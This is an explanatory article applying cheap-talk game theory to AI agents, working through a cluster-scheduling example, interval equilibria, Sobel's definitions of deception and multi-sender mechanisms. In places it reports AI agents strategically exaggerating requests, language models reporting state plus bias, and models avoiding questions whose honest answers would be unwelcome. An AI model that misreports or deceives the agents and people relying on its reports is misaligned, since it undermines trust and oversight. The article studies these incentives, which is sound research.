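# When AI agents with different interests can be expected to tell each other the truth

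## The question and the basic model

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies what one party will tell another when they want different things done with the information. Economists developed it to study people, such as sellers and buyers, or experts and the officials they advise. It also applies to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly plan a step towards a goal, take it with software tools and observe the result. Some agents work entirely inside one organisation, which can inspect and correct them all. Others deal with agents that answer to somebody else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats the second situation separately. When several organisations run agents in a shared environment, none of them controls the whole,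 and misaligned incentives produce new failures.

Bargaining is a clear example. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) starts from Project Deal, a trial at Anthropic in which about seventy people let Claude agents bargain for them. They told their agents what they wanted to buy or sell, what prices they hoped for and how they wanted to negotiate. An agent can hardly bargain well without knowing its owner's price limit, and the other side's agent would benefit greatly from knowing it too.

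The question is when an honest report is the best choice for the agent making it, given how the other agent will use the report. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, complained that economists treated informal talk inconsistently, sometimes assuming that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and sometimes that nobody should believe talk because lying carries no direct penalty. They rejected both assumptions. How much an agent can credibly say depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge and on what, if anything, backs up its claims.

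### A request for computing power

Two agents share a computing cluster. One, the requester, knows what fraction of the cluster its job needs. The other, the scheduler, does not know this fraction and decides how much to grant. The scheduler wants to grant exactly what the job needs, because the job stalls if it gets less and capacity sits idle if it gets more. The requester wants that amount plus a margin b. Here b is 0.12, so the requester wants 0.62 of the cluster for a job that needs 0.50.

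The requester is the sender and the scheduler the receiver. The need is the *state*, written θ. The scheduler's belief about the need before it hears anything is the *prior*; suppose it regards every need from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The margin b is the *bias*. A *message* is whatever the requester transmits, whether a number, a range or a paragraph of pleading. If the scheduler grants a, the payoffs are

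scheduler: −(a − θ)²

requester: −(a − θ − b)²

Saying that an agent "wants" a grant means only that this number is higher for that grant. Because the misses are squared, one large miss is worse than several small ones with the same total.

A *strategy* is a complete rule. The requester's strategy gives a message for every need it might have, and the scheduler's gives a grant for every message it might receive. With squared losses, the scheduler's best grant is the average need among the jobs that would have produced the message. Its expected loss is the variance of the need given the message, which the grant does not affect, plus the squared distance between the grant and that average.

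In an *equilibrium*, neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy. Wolitzky (2024) gives three conditions for this in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. First, the requester has no other message that would get it a grant it prefers, whatever its need. Second, the scheduler has no other grant that would serve it better given its beliefs, whatever message it receives. Third, the scheduler's beliefs follow from the requester's strategy by Bayes' rule for every message the requester actually uses.

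Plain honesty fails the requester's condition. Suppose the requester always states its need and the scheduler always grants what it hears. A requester that needs 0.50 and says so receives 0.50, which is 0.12 less than it wants, so it would do better by saying 0.62. The scheduler might learn to subtract 0.12 from every request, but then the requester does better by adding 0.24, and no fixed discount removes the incentive to exaggerate. In general, if the scheduler could work out every need exactly, a requester with need θ could send the message that belongs to need θ + b and receive the grant it prefers. With a continuous range of needs, this holds for any positive b, however small.

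The continuous range matters because coarse categories can keep an agent honest by preventing it from exaggerating slightly. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias b of 3/16. Honesty still breaks down in this example, because a sender in state 0 that claims 1/4 reduces the gap between the outcome and what it wants from 3/16 to 1/16. With the same four states and b = 0.12, honesty just survives. Telling the truth leaves the outcome 0.12 below what the sender wants, while claiming the next state up leaves it 0.13 above.

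There is always a poor equilibrium, which game theorists call *babbling*. The requester sends the same message whatever its need, and the scheduler ignores all messages and grants 0.50, the average need under its prior. The requester cannot gain by changing its message, because the grant would stay the same, and the scheduler cannot gain by listening, because the message does not depend on the need. This argument holds for any payoffs, as long as messages do not directly affect them.

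Babbling hurts both sides. The scheduler's expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the requester's is that plus b², about 0.098. If the scheduler knew every need, its loss would fall to zero and the requester's to 0.0144. The requester would therefore be willing to commit to honesty before it learns what its job needs, but once it knows, it has a reason to exaggerate. There are also partial equilibria between babbling and full revelation. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in these equilibria the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state.

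### Three meanings of "truthful"

A report can be honest in one sense and not in another, and Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines terms for these differences. Suppose the agents share a language in which each message means "the need lies in this set". A message is true if the actual need lies in the set and a lie if it does not. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual need. Applying these labels requires knowing what the message means and what the actual need is, but not predicting how the scheduler will react.

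Whether the scheduler can infer the need from a message depends on the requester's whole strategy. It can do so exactly when it knows that a requester with any other need would have sent a different message.

Then there is the question whether the report misleads. Sobel calls a message deceptive if some other available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. For a finite number of states he makes this exact. Write μ(·|m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. The message m is deceptive in state θ if there is a message n, after which the receiver gives θ some probability, such that

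μ(·|m) = p · μ(·|n) + (1 − p) · ρ

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. The beliefs after m are the beliefs after n, diluted with error.

| Need | Report | How the scheduler reads it | Literally true? | Exact need recovered? | Scheduler misled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | "0.62" | Subtracts 0.12, grants 0.50 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.50 | "0.62" | At face value, grants 0.62 | No | No | Yes |
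| 0.50 | "Between 0.26 and 1" | Knows the only other message in use is "below 0.26", grants 0.63 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.30 | "Between 0.30 and 1" | At face value, grants 0.65, though it would have believed "0.30" | Yes | No | Yes |

The report "need plus b" is always false but does the scheduler no harm. Sobel compares it to a letter of recommendation that overstates a candidate's abilities to a reader who discounts the overstatement. The coarse report "between 0.26 and 1" is true but rules out only needs below 0.26. It can also harm the scheduler without deceiving anyone. If a requester needs 0.30 and sends this report, the scheduler grants 0.63, which is 0.33 too much. The scheduler would have been better off with the lie "below 0.26", because it would then have granted 0.13, which is only 0.17 too little.

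A rational receiver can still be deceived. Suppose jobs come in two sizes, equally common, and that agents with large jobs always report "large" while agents with small jobs do so half the time. When the scheduler hears "large", it correctly puts the chance of a large job at two thirds. This estimate is right on average, but each agent that reports a small job as "large" still misleads the scheduler. Sobel shows that deception can occur in equilibrium in this way.

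He also proves that the words are arbitrary under cheap talk. If the requester swaps its messages around and the scheduler swaps its readings to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same grants. So an equilibrium determines how much the scheduler learns but not whether the sentences are true. In the cluster example, the requester can tell the truth in any equilibrium if the two agents settle on the right words, but it cannot tell the whole truth for every need.

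### What can stand behind a report

Cheap talk gives honesty the least support, because messages are free and non-binding and the scheduler cannot check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an older rival approach, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which information is verifiable and agents can withhold it but cannot lie. On the cluster, the evidence might be a signed log of a test run, which the requester can attach or leave out but cannot forge. Wolitzky distinguishes the two formally by whether the messages available to the sender depend on the state, as they do with hard evidence, or are the same in every state, as in cheap talk. With hard evidence, silence is also informative, because the scheduler can ask why a requester with a large job would withhold the log.

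Rules can also support truthful reports. In cheap talk, the scheduler hears the message and then does whatever suits it best at that moment. Wolitzky notes that more outcomes are possible if the scheduler can commit in advance to a rule that turns reports into grants and charges, since each decision no longer has to be optimal for it after the fact. Suppose it promises to grant whatever the requester asks for, at a price of 0.24 per unit. The requester's payoff becomes −(a − θ − 0.12)² − 0.24a, which is highest at a = θ, so its best request is exactly what it needs. The price works only if the scheduler knows the requester's bias, the requester weighs the charge on the same scale as the grant, and the promise is credible. Programs have the unusual option of letting each other read their code to help establish that credibility.

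### What an AI agent's interests are

All of this depends on the bias b, and it is not obvious where an AI agent's bias comes from. The simplest source is its owner. The people in Project Deal gave their agents wishes and price limits, and an owner who tells a requesting agent to get 0.12 more than the job needs has set the bias directly.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, describe another answer, a literal view on which an AI system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. They add that the rewards used in training are opaque, because developers first reward a model for predicting text and then modify the reward in complicated ways. A designer may therefore not know an agent's bias, or even its direction. Their applications use the same squared payoffs as the cluster example and treat the bias b as unknown.

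They also describe a more modest reading, in which "preferences" is shorthand for stable, coherent choices. If an agent chooses consistently enough, we can describe it as if it maximised some payoff, without claiming anything about what goes on inside it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 language models for such consistency by having them choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, many of which had no obvious source in training objectives. All 20 models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model's reports may therefore be biased in a way that neither its owner nor its developer intended.

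Coherent choices are weaker evidence of motive than they look, though. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred seven models' rankings of outcomes from their choices, and the rankings predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund one of those outcomes if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. A direct instruction to try hard raised quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Writing tasks are not strategic reports, but promising a model something it appears to like may likewise fail to make it honest.

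Instructions have been the more reliable source of interests one can act on, but their wording matters. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing a sum, and that changes to the prompt, such as masking the social context, reliably moved them towards maximising their own payoff. For a language model, b therefore depends on both the model and its prompt.

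That is one reason to ask for more than a record of honest behaviour. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models play the sender in the requester's game, without the story about a cluster. The typical model announced the state plus its bias, b. With b at 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum, and stressing honesty or payoff in the prompt made little difference. A receiver that has seen enough of these reports can subtract the bias and recover the state. Yet the strategy is, in the paper's words, "fully revealing and therefore not an equilibrium". If the receiver subtracts b, a sender can get exactly the action it wants by adding 2b, but the models did not do this.

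Observed honesty shows what an agent did under one prompt and one course of training. For that honesty to be an equilibrium, it must also be true that no other report would have given the sender a better outcome, in any state, against a receiver that understands the sender's strategy. A scheduler that trusts "need plus b" relies on the requester's habit, which the requester's owner can change by rewriting the prompt, and its developer can change by training the next version on the grants it wins.

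## How much one interested agent can credibly say without proof

The requester in this game cannot credibly report an exact figure, because it would overstate the figure if it expected to be believed, but it can credibly report an interval that contains the figure. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of such a game consists of interval reports. The bias b limits the number of intervals, and therefore how much the receiver can learn.

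### Why only a few different grants can survive

Suppose that an equilibrium includes two different grants, a lower one, a, and a higher one, a′. The requester prefers whichever is closer to the amount it wants, θ + b. It is indifferent when that amount lies exactly halfway between the grants, which happens at the need

θ* = (a + a′)/2 − b

Requesters with smaller needs prefer a and requesters with larger needs prefer a′. The jobs that receive a therefore all have needs of at most θ*. Since the scheduler grants the average need of the jobs behind a message, a cannot exceed θ* either. Putting a ≤ θ* into the formula gives

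a′ − a ≥ 2b

With b = 0.12, any two grants must be at least 0.24 apart, so at most five fit between 0 and 1. Full revelation is therefore impossible, because it would require a different grant for every possible need.

This argument does not require all needs to be equally likely. Wolitzky proves a general version for senders who always want more than the receiver would choose, by at least some fixed margin, and whose preference for higher actions strengthens as the state rises. The proof also shows why the reports are intervals. As the need rises, the requester's preference between two grants switches only once, so the needs behind each grant form an unbroken stretch. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

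### How long the intervals are

When all needs are equally likely, the scheduler's best grant is the midpoint of the interval the message indicates. If two neighbouring intervals with lengths ℓⱼ and ℓⱼ₊₁ meet at the need t, the scheduler grants t − ℓⱼ/2 after the lower message and t + ℓⱼ₊₁/2 after the higher one.

A requester whose need is exactly t must be indifferent between these grants. If it strictly preferred one of them, so would requesters just across the boundary, and they would switch messages. The amount it wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the grants:

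t + b = t + (ℓⱼ₊₁ − ℓⱼ)/4

ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The extra length keeps the requester from claiming the next category up, because the wider that category is, the further its grant overshoots what the requester wants. The requester can therefore be fairly precise about small needs but only vague about large ones.

The N intervals must together fill the range from 0 to 1. Adding up their lengths gives Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, so the first length is

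ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

An equilibrium with N intervals exists exactly when this length is positive, or in other words when N(N − 1) is less than 1/(2b). The largest N that meets this condition is

N* = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For b = 0.12, the expression inside the brackets is about 1.60, so N* is 2. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and the second has length 0.74. The requester can say "below 0.26" and receive 0.13, or say "above 0.26" and receive 0.63. A requester that needs exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 from both grants.

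For b = 0.04, the expression is about 3.07, so N* is 4. The four intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, with cuts at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The scheduler grants 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755, depending on the interval. Even with this small bias, it cannot distinguish a job that needs 0.52 of the cluster from one that needs all of it.

An equilibrium with two intervals exists only when b is less than 1/4. At b = 1/4 the first interval has zero length, and at that value and above, babbling is the only equilibrium.

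The agents cannot avoid this by agreeing on more convenient categories. Suppose b is 0.12 and they decide that "low" means below one half and "high" means above it. The scheduler grants 0.25 or 0.75, so the requester says "high" whenever it wants more than 0.50, which is whenever it needs more than 0.38. A scheduler that notices this will change its grants to 0.19 and 0.69. Their midpoint is 0.44, so the requester now says "high" whenever it needs more than 0.32. If both agents keep adjusting, the cutoff between "low" and "high" moves to 0.29, then to 0.275, and settles at 0.26. With b = 0.25, each adjustment halves the cutoff, until "high" covers every job and gives the scheduler no information.

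### What the scheduler gains by listening

Within an interval of length ℓ, the scheduler's squared error averages ℓ²/12. The need falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the scheduler's total expected loss is the sum of ℓⱼ³/12 over the intervals. For N intervals this works out at

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the scheduler would lose with N equal intervals. The second is the additional loss from making the intervals unequal enough to keep the requester from exaggerating. At b = 0.12, the terms are 0.0208 and 0.0144, for a total of 0.0352.

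| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Scheduler's loss | Share of babbling's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | 42% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0608 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 100% |

Hasani Balyani and colleagues list the same values for the four smallest biases, as a standard for scoring language models. A single unverifiable word from a requester with a bias of 0.12 removes more than half of the scheduler's expected loss. The scheduler would lose even less, only b², or 0.0144, if it let the requester set its own grant.

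The requester's expected loss is always the scheduler's plus b², so before the requester learns its need, both agents rank the equilibria in the same order. Crawford and Sobel showed under somewhat more general conditions that, at this stage, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver (here, the scheduler) does better in that equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

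### Why there are several equilibria

There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from 1 up to N*, and the agents might settle on any of them. With b = 0.04, the scheduler's loss is 0.0833 with babbling, 0.0224 with a single cut at 0.42, 0.0135 with cuts at 0.17 and 0.51, and 0.0132 with the four intervals above. The first cut achieves most of the possible gain. Going from three intervals to four barely reduces the loss, because the extra interval only singles out the 1% of jobs that need less than 0.01.

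Several equilibria can exist because a message means whatever the receiver expects it to mean. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, did not find it compelling to assume that the agents will play the equilibrium both prefer before the sender learns the state, because a sender that already knows the state may prefer another. With b = 0.12, a requester that needs 0.38 wants the 0.50 it would get from babbling, but gets 0.63 in the two-interval equilibrium. Requesters with needs between 0.195 and 0.445, a quarter of the total, prefer the babbling equilibrium.

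The usual methods of ruling out equilibria do not help either. They restrict what a receiver may believe after a message that no sender uses in equilibrium, but since messages don't directly affect payoffs, an equilibrium can have the sender using every available message. Farrell proposed that a receiver should believe a new message, such as "my need lies in this set", if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those whose need lies in the set. Chen and colleagues point out that this test is too strong. In the uniform case with squared losses, it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

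Their own test, called "no incentive to separate", looks only at the sender with the lowest state. An equilibrium passes if this sender does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew its state. The condition is mild because senders here want to look needier than they are, so a scheduler has little reason to doubt a requester that says it needs nothing.

On the cluster, a requester with no need still wants a grant of b. If the scheduler knew the truth, it would grant 0, which is b less than the requester wants. In equilibrium the requester gets half the length of the first interval, ℓ₁/2, which it likes at least as much as 0 as long as ℓ₁ is no more than 4b. With b = 0.12, babbling fails the test because the requester receives 0.50 and would rather reveal that it has no need and get 0. The two-interval equilibrium passes because the requester receives 0.13, almost exactly the 0.12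 it wants.

In this example the test always selects the equilibrium with the most intervals. If an equilibrium's first interval is longer than 4b, another short interval fits below it once the rest are shifted, so an equilibrium with one more interval exists. Otherwise, no further interval fits. With b = 0.04, the three-interval equilibrium fails the test because its first interval has length 0.173, just above the limit of 4b = 0.16. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for a wider class of priors and payoffs, under a regularity condition that the uniform case satisfies.

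Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect real agents to satisfy the condition. The sender may be able to prove that its state is no higher than it really is, and a requester with no need would use such proof to escape from babbling. It may also be that a small share of senders always tell the truth and a small share of receivers always believe what they hear. If the equilibria converge as these shares shrink to zero, their limit must satisfy the condition. The same holds if lying leaves the sender very slightly worse off.

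The last two arguments also assume that strategies are monotone, meaning roughly that senders with higher states never send lower messages. In a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, a trace of honesty can lead to any equilibrium if strategies need not be monotone. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) also assumes monotone strategies and reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Under a standard regularity condition, repeatedly discarding dominated strategies leaves one informative equilibrium, and agents that keep adjusting to each other's last strategy converge to it. For AI agents, the case for the most informative equilibrium is therefore strongest when they share a language in which bigger numbers mean bigger needs. Without such a convention, two agents could remain stuck in babbling.

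Bargaining can leave even less room for credible talk. Chen and colleagues also apply their test to a model by Matthews in which one side, the sender, privately knows its ideal outcome and sends a message. The other side, the proposer, then makes an offer, and the sender either accepts it or falls back on the status quo. At most two offers can arise in equilibrium. After a message signalling flexibility, the proposer offers its own favourite outcome, which the sender always accepts. After a message signalling toughness, it offers a compromise, which the sender sometimes still rejects. A negotiating agent in the sender's position could credibly say whether its owner is flexible or tough, but not how tough.

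### Senders who want the same thing in every state

The size of the grant the requester wants depends on its need, so it wants a fairly small grant when its job is small. Many senders' wishes don't depend on their need in this way. A requester that wanted as much of the cluster as possible, whatever its job, would always send whichever message brought the largest grant. Every message in use would then have to bring the same grant, and the scheduler would learn nothing that affected its decision.

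Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, showed that such a sender can sometimes still influence the receiver. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which it is. The lawmaker passes a reform if the chance that it is good exceeds 3/4, and is indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo at exactly 3/4. Whichever reform is good, the think tank's payoff is 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first passes and 0 if neither does.

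Without advice the lawmaker keeps the status quo. Plain honesty fails, because a believed think tank would always recommend the second reform. The think tank can instead recommend the second reform whenever it is good and also one third of the time when it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the second reform is then good with probability

(1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4

The lawmaker is now indifferent after hearing "second" and can pass that reform half of the time, which gives the think tank 1 on average. Recommending the first reform reveals that it is good, so the lawmaker passes it and the think tank again gets 1. The think tank therefore has no reason to prefer either message. Its recommendation of the second reform, which it favours, is now credible because it is less informative than before.

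Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version of this result. Every way of informing the receiver, honest or not, has a message that gives the sender the lowest payoff. If that payoff is higher than the sender would get from silence, some equilibrium gives the sender exactly that payoff. Here the whole truth gives the think tank at least 1, so some equilibrium gives it exactly 1.

The lawmaker gains less. In Wolitzky's presentation of the same example, its payoff is 1/3 for passing the good reform and −1 for passing the bad one. The lawmaker benefits only from the "first" recommendation, which arrives one time in three, so its expected gain is 1/9, compared with 1/3 under full information.

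The equilibrium also requires the think tank to randomise its message in one state but not in the other, even though it does not care about the state. Wolitzky doubts that this is robust, since any small private preference between the lawmaker's actions would seem to determine the message instead.

In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, the sender doesn't need to randomise. A broker knows how much of an asset an investor should hold and earns a fee on every trade, so the broker wants the investor to trade as much as possible but doesn't care whether the investor buys or sells. If the investor's current position is right on average, the broker can credibly say whether the ideal holding is above or below a cutoff. Credibility therefore depends on whether the sender cares which way the receiver moves, as a requester that always wants more does.

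### Comparisons across several issues

A sender with information on more than one issue can often make credible comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to choose one but doesn't care which. The buyer's values for each good and for not buying are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a value of 1/2 from either good and buys half the time. If the seller truthfully names the better good, the buyer expects a value of 2/3 from it and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller gains nothing by lying, because praising one good lowers the buyer's opinion of the other.

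*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh) extends this idea to senders who favour one issue over another. In its example, a news network knows the seriousness of two political scandals, θ₁ and θ₂, each between 0 and 1. The audience estimates these values as a₁ and a₂. The network wants both scandals to look as serious as possible but cares four times as much about the first, so its payoff is 4a₁ + a₂.

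The network can't credibly say which scandal is worse, because it would always name the first. Suppose instead that we draw a line through the centre of the square of possible states, and the network reports which side the truth is on. Each report gives the audience a pair of estimates. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, so the difference between the network's payoffs from the two reports changes sign. The difference varies continuously with the angle, so it must be zero at some angle, where the network has no reason to lie.

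If the two severities are independent and all values are equally likely, the line that works is approximately

θ₂ = 0.5 + 0.36(θ₁ − 0.5)

If the network plays up the second scandal, the audience's estimates are 0.44 for the first scandal and 0.74 for the second. If it plays up the first, they are 0.56 and 0.26. Either report is worth 2.5 to the network, the same as silence. The audience learns mainly about the second scandal, which matters less to the network. The audience's expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.026 for that scandal, but only to 0.080 for the first.

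Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an informative equilibrium of this kind exists whenever there are two or more issues, the sender's payoff is continuous and does not depend on the state, and the prior rules nothing out. When the payoff is a weighted sum, as here, the sender can keep subdividing the regions until it has revealed almost everything except the weighted total. The receiver's estimate of that total never changes. A requester that always wants more processors and more memory could therefore credibly say which of the two its job needs more, relative to the right benchmark, but not that its needs are high overall.

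Whether the sender benefits from talking depends on its payoff. The receiver's estimate before any message is an average of its estimates after the possible messages, and in equilibrium the sender does equally well under each of those later estimates. A seller of two goods gains from talking because it prefers a lopsided estimate, in which one good stands out. A requester that needs processors and memory in balance prefers a balanced estimate, so it would do better if the scheduler knew neither need. An agent therefore may not volunteer a comparison even if the other side would believe it.

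An agent's comparisons can also lose credibility when the receiver may reject every option. Che et al., in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an agent that agrees with the receiver on which option is best but not on when to reject them all. If the agent always recommended the best option, some recommendations would be more likely than others to persuade the receiver to accept. The agent would then be tempted to recommend those options even when another was better. This distortion is unavoidable when the conflict over rejecting every option is large enough to matter. The seller with two goods avoids it because the goods look identical to the buyer beforehand.

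### When the receiver does not know the bias

The calculations so far assume that the scheduler knows b, but with AI agents it may not. Not knowing the direction of the bias can help communication. Suppose the requester's bias is equally likely to be +0.12 or −0.12. The requester knows which it is, but the scheduler knows only the odds. One equilibrium then has two messages, "low" and "high". A requester that wants more than it needs says "high" when its need is at least 0.38, while one that wants less than it needs says "high" only when its need is at least 0.62.

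These opposite distortions balance. The scheduler grants 0.264 after "low" and 0.736 after "high", and the midpoint stays at 0.50. Its expected loss is 0.0278, compared with 0.0352 in the best equilibrium when it knows the direction of the bias. The requester's expected loss also falls, from 0.050 to 0.029. With biases of +0.30 and −0.30, a scheduler that knew the direction could learn nothing, but one that does not know it can cut its loss from 0.083 to 0.058. This benefit depends on the two directions being about equally likely. Disclosing an agent's bias therefore does not always make its reports more useful.

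Chakraborty and Harbaugh examined a related case, in which the receiver is unsure of the preferences of a sender who reports on several issues. If the sender is one of a finite number of types, an informative equilibrium exists as long as there are more issues than types, so four issues are enough for three types. If one type is expected and the others are unlikely, then under mild conditions the receiver can still learn from the expected type, while the unlikely types always recommend the same action. Communication also survives when the sender's preferences depend slightly on the state, in the weaker sense that the sender can gain very little by lying.

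### Finding a good equilibrium

The uniform case with squared losses has a formula for its equilibria, but most problems that agents face will not. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies games with finite lists of states and actions and arbitrary payoffs. Finding some equilibrium is trivial, because babbling always is one, but finding one close to the best for the sender, or for both sides together, is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for all cases would also solve a large family of search problems for which computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists. Even deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does is NP-hard.

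The proof encodes logical puzzles as cheap-talk games with many states and many actions. It concerns the worst case, so typical games may be much easier. The margin of error it rules out is only about one part in 114,000 of the range of payoffs, though Babichenko and colleagues did not try to find the largest margin for which the result holds. The difficulty comes from the sender's inability to commit. If the sender could commit in advance to a rule for choosing messages, a standard linear program would find the best rule quickly.

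Fast methods also exist without commitment in some restricted cases: when the number of states is small and fixed, when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, or when the receiver has only two actions. The last case includes an agent that must either approve or refuse a request, however many facts the decision might depend on. The sender can always reach its best equilibrium payoff with no more messages than there are states.

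## Adding a second sender, a mediator or more rounds

A scheduler that hears from one requester has nothing to compare the report with. If a second agent that knows the same facts also reports, each agent has to consider what the other will say, which can make exact reports credible even when both are biased. With a single requester, the scheduler can still learn more if the report passes through a noisy channel or a neutral mediator.

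### Two senders reporting one number

Suppose two agents know what a job needs, both want 0.12 more than that, and they report privately at the same time. The scheduler grants the lower of the two figures. If one agent tells the truth, the other cannot raise the grant by overstating the need, and understating it would only lower the grant. So neither agent gains by lying if the other is honest, and when both are honest the scheduler learns the exact need.

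This fails if one agent can read the other's report before sending its own. The agent that reports first can add 0.12, and the other will repeat the figure, since both then get what they want. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that no equilibrium is fully revealing when the receiver consults two experts in sequence. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. In the opposed case, an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can even produce full revelation.

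Opposed biases raise a different problem when the reports are simultaneous. Suppose the requester wants 0.12 more than the job needs, while a power manager wants 0.12 less to save electricity. The requester reports 0.62 and the power manager reports 0.50. Either the job needs 0.50 and the requester exaggerated, or it needs 0.62 and the power manager understated it. The scheduler cannot tell which, but it can deter both lies by granting 0.80 whenever it sees this pair of reports, because 0.80 is too much even for a requester that needs 0.50 and wants 0.62.

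The 1999 draft of Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* showed that responses of this kind can support full revelation exactly when the sizes of two opposed biases add up to no more than half the range of states. Here they add up to 0.24, below the limit of 0.50. But a scheduler that can't commit to a response in advance grants 0.80 only if it believes the job needs 0.80, and neither agent reported that number.

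Battaglini rules out such beliefs by supposing that each expert has a small chance of misreading the state and observing a random one. Honest reports then sometimes conflict by accident. If all needs and all misreadings are equally likely, each report is equally likely to be the mistaken one, so the scheduler grants roughly the midpoint. An agent that wants an extra 0.12 can then get it by adding 0.24 to its report. Battaglini proves that with a one-dimensional state, no equilibrium with literally truthful reports survives these mistakes. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives them. The rule of granting the lower figure doesn't survive them either.

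### Two senders reporting two numbers

The result changes when the state has two dimensions. Suppose a job needs a fraction p of the cluster's processors and a fraction m of its memory, and two agents know both numbers. The processor agent wants the allocation to be p + 0.10 of the processors and m + 0.05 of the memory, while the memory agent wants p + 0.05 of the processors and m + 0.10 of the memory.

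On a chart with processors along the bottom and memory up the side, the job's need is a point. Suppose an arrow runs from this point to the grant the processor agent wants, and a line passes through the point at right angles to the arrow. Moving the grant away from the need along this line, in either direction, takes it further from what the processor agent wants, so the agent would have no reason to lie if its report could move the grant only along this line. The same holds for the memory agent and its own line, and the two lines cross only at the true need.

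Battaglini's construction gives each agent exactly this limited influence. The scheduler asks the memory agent for 2p + m because that value is the same for all grants on the processor agent's line. It asks the processor agent for p + 2m, which is constant along the memory agent's line. If a job needs 0.40 of the processors and 0.30 of the memory, the honest answers are 1.10 and 1.00, and the scheduler can work out both needs from them.

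If the processor agent answers 1.09 instead of 1.00, the grant becomes 0.37 of the processors and 0.36 of the memory. The agent gains some memory but loses processors, and its squared distance from the grant it wants rises from 0.0125 to 0.0170. Answering 0.91 increases the squared distance by the same amount.

Only the directions of the biases matter, not their size. In the published version, Battaglini (2002) states that full revelation is generically possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. The exception is when the two biases lie along the same line, because the agents' own lines then coincide. The construction also still works when there are occasional misreadings, because every pair of answers corresponds to some possible need, so the scheduler never has to interpret a contradiction. The agents do not need to know each other's biases in full.

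The scheduler, however, must know the direction of both biases. If it is wrong by 10 degrees about the direction of the processor agent's bias, that agent can shift the grant by about 0.02 in its own favor. This requirement is a serious one for AI agents, because their designers may not even know the sign of a bias.

### When the state space has edges

Battaglini's result assumes an unbounded plane, but clusters and budgets are limited. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) describe a government that divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other the military. Under Battaglini's construction, each adviser would report the right amount for the item the other favours. The two reports can add up to more than the whole budget, which would leave a negative amount for healthcare.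 The government then needs some way to respond to reports that cannot both be true.

Ambrus and Takahashi give an exact test for whether a suitable response exists. If one sender reports state A and the other reports state B, either the state is B and the first sender lied, or it is A and the second lied. In each case, the actions that the liar would prefer to the truthful outcome form a disc, and the receiver needs an action outside both discs. Full revelation is impossible if, for some pair of states, the discs together cover every action the receiver might take.

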